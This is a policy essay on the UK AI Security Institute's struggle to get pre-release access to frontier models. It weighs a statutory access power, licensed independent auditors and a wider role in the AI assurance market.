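The institute's new name probably did not cause the dispute. It had been the AI Security Institute for about 18 months and in that time had tested several of the most powerful models. Its access had been no better under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, when three of the four main developers reportedly failed to provide the early access it wanted. A critic told PoliticsHome at the time that the government's approach was "reliant on the goodwill of AI companies". In September 2026 Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, so it would presumably have refused a British safety institute too.

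The June restrictions, which applied to all foreigners, suggest the same thing. The European Commission, whose AI Office does not have "security" in its name, protested that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

The American government's view of the models as a security matter was much more important than what the foreign testers called themselves. Once officials regard a model as a tool for breaking into networks, they have a reason to keep it from foreigners until they have protected their own systems.

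A security mandate can still make access harder to get. The British testers often want a version with the safeguards switched off, which is the version a foreign government would least want to leave its country. A bias researcher could usually work with the ordinary version. Needing only the ordinary version helps when a government allows allies to have some versions of a model, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1.

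### Testing by permission

Testers who rely on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid offending it. Suppose the institute finds a serious weakness a week before a launch. If it publishes the finding, the company may refuse to send the next model. It can keep its access by telling only the company, but then the public uses the product without knowing about the weakness. There is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding to keep its access. The companies do publish some of its criticisms in their own reports, but they choose which ones. AI Now wants evaluation insulated from industry partnerships because of this dependence on the companies.

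In the autumn it became clear that the institute's access to models also depended on the White House. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented the industry's biggest advances. But Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from the institute, which forced them to either comply or annoy the Trump administration.

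British ministers have power over the institute too. The institute published its letter on loss of control because Burnham asked it to. A prime minister who found the warning inconvenient might have kept it private, and the institute's place in the Cabinet Office would have made that easy.

### A legal power to require access

Parliament could require developers to submit their models. Ministers seemed open to legislation at first. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, was asked about powers for the institute and repeated the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful AI systems. Asked again that July, Clark said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and did not mention powers for the institute. In December an MP called for a "strengthened statutory remit" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). In a June 2026 debate,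 the government was still defending regulation at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

That policy suits a hiring tool, which a regulator can examine in an employer's office, but not an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company is using it yet. Two parliamentary committees asked for an AI bill in the autumn, but Downing Street said only, on 30 November, that Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and had offered them the institute's help.

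A legal power to demand models would make the institute more independent of companies, because a developer could not punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. It would have helped less against the White House, because Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. If British law required an American company to hand over a model and American law forbade it, the company would almost certainly obey American law and might leave the British market. A British power would therefore work best alongside an agreement with Washington.

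### Independent auditors

Another remedy is to have private auditors test the models. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the American centre license and oversee these auditors, Transformer reports. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations. Burnham's proposed guardrails also include independent checks.

American auditors could examine a model that the US government refused to let out of the country, although the British government would still need permission to see the results. These auditors would have a different independence problem, because the company would pay them. Licensing auditors would help if the licensing body could withdraw a licence for careless work and companies could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

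### A wider role in the testing market

In Tech Policy Press on 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the institute make itself useful in ways that depend less on early access. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that check whether AI systems work as claimed. The government had already published plans for this market in the technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

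The institute would develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a common standard, so that new firms would not have to build their own tools. It would also help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical services such as power or water, where Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain needs domestic testers. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing bodies, could then certify the firms that met those requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on subjects such as how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done.

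They acknowledge that assurance work would go beyond the institute's remit as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. This work would answer part of the older complaint about laboratory tests, since private firms could examine a product where people use it. But it would not replace tests before release, because a firm that later checks a water company's software can't give the government early warning that a new model helps people make weapons.

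Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They say it should not become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services. But it already gives out research grants through the Alignment Project and its Challenge Fund. With roughly 100 employees, it would have to hire more people for the assurance work or move some off evaluations. Moving them would leave fewer people to test the next model like Mythos when a company did share one.
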